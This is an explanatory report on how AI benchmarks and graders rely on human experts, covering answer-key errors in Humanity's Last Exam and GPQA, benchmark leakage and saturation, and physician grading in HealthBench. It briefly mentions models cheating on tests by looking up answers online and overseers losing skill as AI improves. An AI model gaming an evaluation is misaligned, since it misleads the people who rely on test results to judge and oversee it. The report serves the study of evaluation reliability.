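# How checks on AI depend on human experts, and what happens if there are fewer of them

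## Where human experts enter a test of an AI system

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Developers use it to decide whether a new model is ready for release, governments to judge its risks, and buyers to choose between products. Most current tests concern large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to requests in words or code. These models now do some tasks at the level of trained professionals, and a tester without that training often cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one that reads well. Testers therefore turn to specialists such as physicians, biologists, mathematicians and software engineers. But AI is taking over some of the work through which specialists learn and keep their skills. If that left fewer experts, or weaker ones, some tests could become less reliable, though people disagree about how serious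 this would be.

### How a test works

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, describes the usual procedure. The tester first decides what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and picks a set of tasks that measures it. The tester then tries out instructions and settings on some of the tasks and saves the rest for the final run. In that run, the model usually attempts each task several times because its answers can vary. A simple program can then mark multiple-choice answers, but an essay or a treatment plan needs a human grader or an automated grader, which is an AI model that scores other models' answers. Finally, the tester reads transcripts to look for bugs and for cheating, such as the model searching for the answers online.

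A **benchmark** is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, writes a repair, and succeeds if the repaired program passes tests hidden from the model.

The **gold label** is the answer or grade that counts as correct when a system is scored. In a multiple-choice exam, it is the letter in the answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, the reference is the "gold patch", the fix that a human programmer originally wrote.

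A **rubric** is a written list of criteria, each with points, for grading an open-ended answer. A rubric for advice about chest pain might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting that the patient wait until morning. Experts can still disagree when they apply the same rubric, so testers measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two experts, working separately, give the same grade to the same work.

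A **human baseline** is a measure of how well or how quickly people do the same tasks as the AI. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, people with doctorates answer about 65% correctly, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026). Such figures mean little unless readers know how they were measured, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part and how they were recruited, or to explain why there is no baseline.

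In **domain red-teaming**, specialists in a field probe a model for dangerous or wrong behaviour that only they would recognise. A virologist might ask the model for help with a laboratory procedure and judge whether the reply would work in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts red-teaming, where the tester adapts to the model, with benchmarks, where the inputs stay fixed.

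A benchmark is **saturated** when leading models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is saturated.

### Six jobs for experts

Specialists do six different jobs in these tests:

1. They write the questions or tasks.
2. They fix the correct answers, or write the rubric where no single answer is correct.
3. They do the tasks themselves, to supply a human baseline.
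4. They grade open-ended work.
5. They probe models for dangerous knowledge and for errors that a layperson would miss.
6. They find mistakes in tests that already exist.

The last job gets the least attention, and it can be large. SWE-bench Verified was a repair of an earlier benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI later took 138 of those 500 that one of its models had not solved consistently, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. These reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected repairs that worked. That share does not carry over to the whole benchmark, because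 the 138 were selected for being troublesome, but the flawed problems still number about 82, or one in six of the 500 that had passed the first review.

Specialist knowledge matters even more when the questions are more obscure. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions across many fields. Outside experts reviewed the questions and answers, AI models made eight attempts at each question as a cross-check, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the repairable questions, which saved another 1,143. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved, each tagged with the kind of specialist who might settle it. The eight models tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, so errors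 in the exam had caused some of the models' apparent failures.

### Stored and live expert input

Stored expert input is work already on record, which testers can reuse after the expert who did it has left the field. It includes questions, answer keys, gold labels, rubrics and human baselines. Live expert input is work that experts must do afresh for each new model or test, such as grading new outputs. Red-teaming is also live, because a new model may contain information that the last one did not. A search for errors is live work, but the corrections it produces are stored.

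If a profession shrinks, even the benchmarks it has already supplied can become less useful, because stored input loses value over time for two reasons.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. A gap half as large as its uncertainty gives 0.78. They class 0.7 or above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. This count depends on how strongly the formula lets the number of questions reduce the uncertainty. Other settings hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks but moved most of them into a different category.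 Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though that trend was not statistically significant on its own. Expert-curated benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have learned the task. Even then, someone has to write harder questions if testers want to know which of two strong models is better.

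The other reason is leakage, also called contamination: test questions, often with their answers, get into the text on which developers train their models, and the score then partly measures memory. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly through code repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to filter out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of leakage from an experiment on four publicly available models. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answer options and the correct answers. It reproduced 34.6% of the main GPQA set, while the other three reproduced none of it. When the experimenters gave no credit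 for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. The method counts only exact copies, so it would miss a model that had learned the questions without memorizing them word for word.

OpenAI found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It now favours tasks that domain experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Keeping tasks private protects against leakage but perhaps not against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, although they had only four private ones to compare. Replacing a leaked or saturated benchmark has usually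 required more expert work.

### The dispute

The case that few experts are needed starts from the ways in which a model differs from a person:

1. A tester can copy a model exactly and rerun it on the same case as often as the budget allows. Nobody can do this with a surgeon or a lawyer.
2. A tester can put thousands of questions with known answers to every model and score them by machine.
3. So a tester can measure a model's error rate more precisely, and compare models more fairly, than any profession measures its own members.
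4. The known answers remain on file when the people who wrote them retire.
5. Therefore a modest amount of expert work can support a very large amount of checking, and AI is easier to check than a human profession.

NAAIMES recommends automated evaluation for its scale and consistency. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, adds that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every aim. In one analysis, NIST compared 22 leading models on the same three benchmarks, including GPQA.

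The opposing case accepts the first three premises and attacks the fourth:

1. The known answers come from the profession. A score measures agreement with what its members wrote down.
2. Those answers wear out, and in law, medicine or finance the facts behind them also change.
3. To replace them, and to judge work that has no answer key, testers need unaided experts: specialists who can do or judge the work without AI help.
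4. People gain and keep that ability through practice, and AI is taking over the practice.
5. Therefore the check weakens if the profession does.

Reruns reduce random error but do not answer the first of these points, because a mistake in the answer key stays the same however often the model sits the exam. The flaws in Humanity's Last Exam remained until specialists looked for them. The third premise is more open to challenge. NAAIMES calls for human judgements to validate an automated grader, but only on a representative sample, so a small group of good experts might be enough to validate a grader that then marks many thousands of answers. Some experts would still be needed, though it is unclear how many. In some fields the answer can also be checked without human judgement, as when a game ends in a win or a loss.

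Ahmad Al-Dahle, the chief technology officer of Airbnb, used games to make the opposite point in a May 2026 opinion piece for VentureBeat. The program AlphaZero could teach itself Go and chess at superhuman level because the rules never change and every game ends with a clear result. Professional work lacks both features, since legislators pass new laws and it may take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Al-Dahle grants that rubrics reduce the need for human evaluators, but holds that a rubric captures only what its writer knew to measure. He expects models to keep scoring well on benchmarks for perhaps a decade after the last person who deeply understood a subfield has retired, so nobody will notice the loss. The decade is a guess, not a research finding. He says no method exists today for evaluating AI without human judgement, but concedes that researchers may yet find one through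 better synthetic data or reliable self-correction.

The World Economic Forum article, which gives its author's views and not the Forum's, is about people who supervise AI in daily use. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. The author's "oversight paradox" is that overseers stay competent through practice, but a better system gives them less of it, so oversight can weaken as the AI improves. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in around 55% of cases where they could have caught the automation's mistake by checking. Those pilots trusted the automation too much, which is different from losing the skill to fly. The article doesn't discuss people who write or grade tests, and its argument applies to them only if they too hand their ordinary work to AI.

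### Two routes to a smaller expert pool

The expert pool is the people who, at a given time, could do this checking work competently and without AI help. It can shrink through deskilling, which covers two effects that need separate evidence. People may lose an ability after they hand a task to a machine, or they may never acquire it.

Practising experts may lose skill. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, and raises the question of when that lawyer would stop noticing a strategic omission. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots already do. Researchers have looked for such losses among endoscopists and programmers. Skill can decline without any change in the number of qualified people, so a count of licences or job titles would miss the decline.

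New experts may also never be trained. Al-Dahle worries mainly about this. He says AI has taken over document review, first-pass research and other junior work, and that hiring of new graduates at major technology companies has halved since 2019. Beginners who do find jobs may still not learn. Crowston, a researcher who studies how programmers learn and keep their skills, told Scientific American that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. Tests would not suffer until later, because today's specialists could keep writing and grading them until they retired. In the *Journal of Expertise*, Rousse and Scapini offer an answer they call exploratory, which is to rebuild apprenticeship partly around AI, with human mentors who make sure that beginners still gain experience of their own.

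## Science exams written by specialists

Exams with an answer key rely mostly on work that experts have already done. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even with access to the web. Guessing would give 25%.

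Testers often use a subset called Diamond, which has 198 questions. To ensure the questions were difficult, it includes only those that most non-experts got wrong. An answer was accepted as correct only if two experts besides the author also arrived at it. This makes errors in the answer key unlikely, because two other people would have to repeat the author's mistake, but it also excludes sound questions that were too hard for one of the checkers. And since the checkers had to get every Diamond question right for it to be included, the 65% for the larger set is not a human baseline for Diamond.

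GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond in 2023, and the leading models reached about 94% in 2026, so the exam has little left to measure in the best models. A model that scores 94% misses about 12 of the 198 questions, and it is unclear from the score how many of those misses are due to mistakes in the answer key. The key is still useful for other research. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used Diamond as one of four sources of known answers to compare methods for detecting faulty AI reasoning.

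### How Humanity's Last Exam came together

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, set out to build a much harder exam. Their 2026 paper with the exam's contributors, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could become a co-author. Mathematics makes up 41% of the 2,500 public questions, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

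Before any reviewer saw a question, several models, including GPT-4o and o1, tried to answer it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews to help its contributor improve it. The organisers and a second round of reviewers chose the public exam and a private set from about 6,000 candidates. They hold back the private set to detect models that have learned the public questions.

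Reviewers concentrated on whether a question followed the guidelines. They did not have to verify each solution in full, because many questions were too specialised for that. The answer key often depended on the contributor alone, whereas GPQA Diamond had required two other experts to reach the same answer.

That was risky, because a filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. An exam can therefore contain many errors even if its contributors seldom make mistakes. For illustration, if 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them got past the models, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that survived the filter, or 16%.

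### How many keys are wrong

The organisers knew of the problem and looked for errors before release. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full. The students, the organisers and the questions' authors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and repeated the process on another 200. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. If that figure comes from the second sample alone, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

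FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, gave a much higher estimate in July 2025, reporting that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. In their reply, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cite a review of biology, chemistry and health questions in which experts disputed roughly 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to reject a question. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed and that showed the answer key was right. The two organisations add that some outside critics looked for proof of an answer when the question asked only for the most plausible option.

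They also defend questions that draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, since these test knowledge that is not on the internet. This aim is reasonable, but it makes the answers hard to check. If only one person's experiments support an answer, others can confirm it only by repeating them, and they may have nobody to ask about it once that person has left the field.

### Repairing the exam

Zhai and colleagues released HLE-Verified in February 2026. Their employer, Alibaba, develops some of the models they tested. They judged each question's problem, final answer and worked solution separately. In the first stage, in-house experts weighed the outside reviews and the models' attempts, and passed a question only if they had positive grounds to think both the problem and the answer were sound. They passed 668 questions.

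The second stage rescued 1,143 questions. The two repair teams corrected the problem first, then the solution, then the answer. They had to preserve what each question was meant to test, and if they could not, they marked the question as beyond repair. Models generated further proposed corrections, but in-house experts chose the final version or combined several proposals.

The 689 unresolved questions remain in the release. Some rely on unstated conventions or on references the team did not have, and the experts could not agree on others. Which experts were available probably mattered too. The team's specialists came from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers could not decide on at least two thirds of the problem statements in engineering and in the humanities and social sciences. The share was nearly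 as high in physics, although the team had physicists. Reviewers could usually reach a verdict on the mathematics questions in this group, and they judged 37% of the answers wrong.

Some errors were plain. One key placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements in the wrong part of the brainstem, when the correct location is the midbrain. Other errors are more debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes the next words and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target would accept if both were the same model. The probability of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio P(target)/P(draft), which is 1 for identical models, so the target should always accept. The original key gave a rate below 1 because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the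 two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, reasoning that the rounding comes from the hardware, not the method. An engineer who had run the test might prefer the original answer, so a correction can depend on which expert makes it.

### What the repairs did to the scores

The average gain of 7 to 10 percentage points is based on results for seven models, whose gains ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the questions whose problem or answer had changed, the gains were about 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on these. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam is 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which would be expected if about a quarter of the questions had changed and all the others, including the unresolved ones, had stayed in. The corrected scores may therefore still be too low.

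Scores on the original exam were too low, but they put the seven models in the right order. The correction only separated two models that had been tied. It also narrowed some gaps, including Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from 7.1 points on the original exam to 4.9 on the corrected one.

Adding a flat ten points would not correct an older score, because the effect of a wrong answer key depends on the model. A model loses nothing to a wrong key on a question it would have missed anyway. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint that introduced the benchmark, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. Wrong keys can hardly have hidden much knowledge in models that missed nearly every question. The researchers thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. In February 2026, the best model in HLE-Verified scored 40.4% on the original text-only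 questions and 48.2% on the corrected ones.

Faulty questions have held back later models' scores far more. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues tested newer models on the exam's text-only physics questions and had physicists examine the apparent failures. The physicists found 86 of the 202 questions faulty, and the team dropped these instead of repairing them, leaving 116. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%, but raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, only from 24.3% to 38.8%.

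| Model | Questions | Original exam | After correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 2.7% | – | Phan and colleagues |
| o1 | All | 8.0% | – | Phan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Text-only | 33.4% | 43.3% | Zhai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text-only | 39.0% | 46.8% | Zhai and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text-only | 40.4% | 48.2% | Zhai and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text-only physics | 41.0% | 64.9% | Ansari and colleagues |
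| Claude Fable 5 | Text-only physics | 47.0% | 75.7% | Ansari and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Text-only physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | Ansari and colleagues |

The physics results are not comparable with the rows above them, because they cover one subject and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 could use software tools. The "before" and "after" figures also refer to different sets of questions. The physicists found that more than two fifths of the 202 original questions were faulty, which left 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's 47.3% on the original set is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of 116 would be 82%. Dropping the faulty questions is therefore enough to account for the whole rise.

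### Telling a wrong key from a wrong model

In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a disagreement between a model's answer and the answer key is now weak evidence that the model is wrong. It was good evidence when specialists still outscored the models. Ansari and colleagues had a physicist who knew the subfield review each of the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on in every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its key in 86 cases, the automated grader in 4 and the model in 8. Across all six physics benchmarks they audited, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases.

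Someone who would score lower than the model can still make this judgement, because checking a derivation is usually easier than finding it, and some faults are visible without any calculation. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, asked for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins to three decimal places. The reviewer noticed that the author had not said which of two common conventions applied. They give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the question had no single answer.

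Reviewers have to know the subfield, and few people do. Ansari and colleagues drew mainly on Yale's physics faculty and graduate researchers, but they reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they had too few experts in the required fields. They also didn't have the official solutions, so their physicists had to derive the answers themselves. If the physicists had needed an AI model for this, they would have been checking one model against another.

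An audit of a model's failures also cannot find a wrong answer key that the model matched. The model may have made the same mistake as the question writer or seen the key in training. If auditors check only failures, as they did for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, their corrections can only raise the model's score.

Models can do much of the search for suspect answer keys. In the simplest method, researchers look at the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied this method to 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. The researchers rechecked any question that at most one model had answered correctly against the exam papers, and found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model had not seen.

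Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the whole pattern of answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for faulty questions. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who got what right. A question looks suspicious if able test-takers miss it while weak ones get it right. Of the 200 questions that Land and Bikel's indicator ranked as most suspect, 95% had a wrong or subjective label. This method probably helps least with the hardest questions, where strong and weak models both fail.

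A model can also judge the answer key directly. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined the keys of 612 medical exam questions without seeing other models' answers. It objected to 136 keys. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, accepted 125 of the objections. Removing these 125 questions raised the score of each of the study's twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

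The same audit gives a rough idea of how far to trust a consensus of models. On 94 questions that no model had solved, at least eight of the twelve models had agreed on an answer. The objection to the answer key held up in 59 of these, and in 45 the reviewer gave the same answer as the consensus. So even by the judgement of another model, the consensus was right only about half the time. Clinicians have yet to rule on the disputed questions, and their verdict could raise or lower that figure.

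When experts have checked such flags, they have checked only a few. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI auditor examined 1,047 answers to medical calculations, and at least four of the five found fault with 279 of them. Physicians agreed that there was an error in all seven reviews they carried out at that stage, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about the other flags.

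Most of these projects use machines to choose which questions a person should check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes statistical signals that direct experts to ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), when all the models failed a question, mathematicians sent it back to its author for another review.

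Zhai and colleagues used models in the same way for Humanity's Last Exam. If several strong models all failed a question, experts might re-examine it, but they never used agreement among the models to decide the answer. It is hard to say how much this helped, because the team doesn't report how many errors the models exposed that the specialists had missed. The models' confidence was a weak signal at best, since on questions with a faulty problem statement, average confidence rose by only 2 to 11 points after the repair.

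These results support part of the case that few experts are needed. An auditor that narrows 1,047 answers to 279 saves physicians almost three quarters of the reading, although any error it misses stays in the answer key. The final decision is harder to hand over to models. They learn from much of the same text and can share a mistake, so agreement among twelve models is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent reviewers. Experts are left with fewer answers to check, but the work is more demanding because the easy cases are gone and each remaining one may need a specialist from a different subfield.

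### Answers from experiments

A laboratory experiment can supply an answer that nobody knew beforehand. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions based on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments come from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models' training data. A model reads a description of the set-up and the measurements and predicts the result, with web search switched off so it cannot look up the paper.

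The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, got about 20% right on questions in their own subfields. Some models did better than the experts, but this doesn't cast doubt on the answer key, because the correct answers came from experimental results.

The experts were far better than the models at knowing when they could answer. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They got about 5% right on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating the models gave. The experts' ratings also tracked how well the models would do. People who check exam keys need a related skill when they decide whether a question has a definite answer, though Sehwag and colleagues did not test their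 experts on that task.

Although the exam's answers came from experiments, specialists still spent 7,380 hours on it at a cost of $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question. They chose the papers, extracted the results, wrote plausible wrong options and decided how close a numerical prediction had to be to count as correct. For open-ended questions, they wrote rubrics of up to ten criteria, which an automated grader then applied. The background knowledge they supplied for each question raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, whereas background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

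The questions may still contain errors because a specialist misread a paper or set too narrow a range, or because a published result fails when another laboratory repeats the experiment. The questions will also stop being useful once developers train models on papers from 2025, and specialists will then have to write new ones from newer experiments.

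## Physicians' grades as the standard for medical answers

Testers use physicians' judgement as the standard for medical answers because no experiment or derivation can show which reply is best when a patient describes a symptom and asks what to do. Several replies may be medically sound but differ in how much they explain or how soon they send the patient to a doctor. A leading example of this approach is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it.

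### From a conversation to a score

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them simulated by AI models. Each ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a health professional. Physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria and a median of 11 per conversation. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 general ones recur across many.

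A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good reply should contain, and as low as −10 if it describes an error or dangerous advice. The automated grader, GPT-4.1, takes the conversation, the reply and one criterion as input, and outputs whether the reply meets that criterion. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

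Suppose a man writes that he started a new blood-pressure tablet last week, an ACE inhibitor, and that his tongue has begun to swell. He asks whether he can take an antihistamine and go to bed. Physicians might write these five criteria, and a model's reply might meet four of them:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him in the first two sentences to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | +10 |
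| Tells him not to take another tablet | +7 | No | 0 |
| Names the tablet as a likely cause | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Uses words a layperson would understand | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Says an antihistamine should bring the swelling down | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 10 of the 25 positive points and scores 0.40. Without the remark about the antihistamine, which usually does not work on this kind of swelling, it would have scored 0.72.

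Physicians choose how many points a reply should lose for leaving out the warning about the tablet. The facts of medicine don't settle whether it should be seven or four, and the choice can matter a lot. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. One criterion gave 10 points for telling the user to call for help at once, and another deducted 10 for failing to do so. A reply that recommended fluids, worth 7 points, but didn't tell the user to call for help scored −3 out of a possible 25.

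### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from physicians to check whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as physicians would. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one of the 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these grades.

Macro-F1 measures how closely two graders agree, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met". The score for "met" is the number of cases that both graders marked "met", divided by the average of the two graders' "met" counts. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Perfect agreement gives 1. The measure is useful here because physicians marked 77% of the cases "met". A grader that marked everything "met" would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.43.

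By this measure, the model agrees with a physician about as closely as another physician does, so its score of 0.71 is better than it looks. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the test on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians.

An automated grader still can't fully replace physicians, because a single grader can be consistently too strict or too lenient, whereas differences among physicians partly cancel out. In ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 agreed with physicians nearly as well as two groups of physicians agreed with each other (0.759 against 0.772). Yet it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This strictness lowers every model's score but changes the ranking less. When Zheng and colleagues switched to a grader trained on physicians' decisions, four of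 the top five models stayed in the top five.

OpenAI's test also covered only the shared criteria, but most of a HealthBench score depends on criteria specific to one conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and tested automated graders on 997 decisions, most of them about specific criteria. The best grader scored 0.851 against the physicians' final verdicts, while individual physicians scored 0.756 against each other. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a verdict that physicians have discussed and settled varies less than one physician's opinion, but they suggest that the grader can handle specific criteria too.

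### Why physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied the grades OpenAI had collected from 186 of the 262 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate varied by topic, from 19.2% on how replies express uncertainty to 30.0% on whether they ask for missing information, and was 25.8% on emergency referrals. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to settle them.

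Most of this disagreement remains unexplained. The criterion physicians were applying accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. No medical specialty stood out, and a statistical model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Removing the votes of seven outlier graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

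Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation was ambiguous or left out facts the user could have supplied, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. The rate was only 13.4% when medicine itself had no firm answer, perhaps because physicians find it easy to agree that a reply should admit what nobody knows. Even so, these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. The quality of the reply explained a similar share, as physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagreed about those in between.

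Some of the rest may be chance. A physician might grade the same reply differently a second time, but none of the physicians here graded a reply twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of the cases with atypia, a borderline finding. If chance plays a large part, asking more physicians would help testers more than choosing them more carefully. A third opinion on every disputed case would take about 6,600 more grades, an increase of 11%.

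The criteria with the most support from physicians do little to separate models. On a subset of HealthBench whose criteria at least two physicians had validated, OpenAI reported scores of 88.7% for GPT-4o and 95.7% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. On the whole benchmark, they scored 32.0% and 67.2%. The validated criteria are also more general and so easier to meet, but most of the gap between the two models came from criteria that fewer physicians had confirmed.

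### Junior and senior physicians

If experienced physicians became scarce, testers might turn to younger ones. ClinConsensus offers some evidence on how much difference that would make. Its 2,500 cases come from Chinese medical practice, and each has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians separately graded replies from the same 11 models to 250 cases, with each group making 82,500 decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still in training. The other had 45, nearly all attending physicians, who are more senior.

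Macro-F1 between junior and senior physicians' grades ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the replies. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on junior graders. However, the scores don't show which group was right when they differed, or how much of the disagreement came from seniority, since physicians of the same rank disagree too.

Agreement was lowest on replies from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, many of which were plausible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the benchmark, and the two groups' agreement on its replies was 0.812, so better models are not always harder to grade.

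Physicians do much worse when they write the replies themselves. Zheng and colleagues had one group of physicians answer 285 of the cases and another group grade the answers. On average, the answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models met between 40% and 52%, even with the stricter GPT-5.1 as grader.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024, physicians in OpenAI's tests could still improve the models' answers by editing them, although physicians working alone scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that on HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark, GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

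These human baselines partly reflect how physicians write. A busy doctor names the next few steps, while a rubric gives points for everything a complete answer might include. A physician who scores low as a writer can therefore still be qualified to grade, because a grader only has to recognise whether an item is present and whether it matters.

### Criteria depend on place and time

Criteria for grading medical answers often don't carry over from one country to another, as an answer key in physics should. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had an AI model judge how well HealthBench would fit Japan. The model classed 82.1% of the conversations as usable without change, but the accompanying criteria were usable as written in only 39.1% of cases by its judgment. Patients everywhere ask similar questions, but good advice depends on the local drugs,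 guidelines and emergency services.

In one case from the Japanese adaptation, a user described acute chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number. The original case was Brazilian, and its translated criteria gave credit for Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not suggesting aspirin. The reply scored 0.51 under those criteria and 0.84 under criteria that Japanese physicians had revised.

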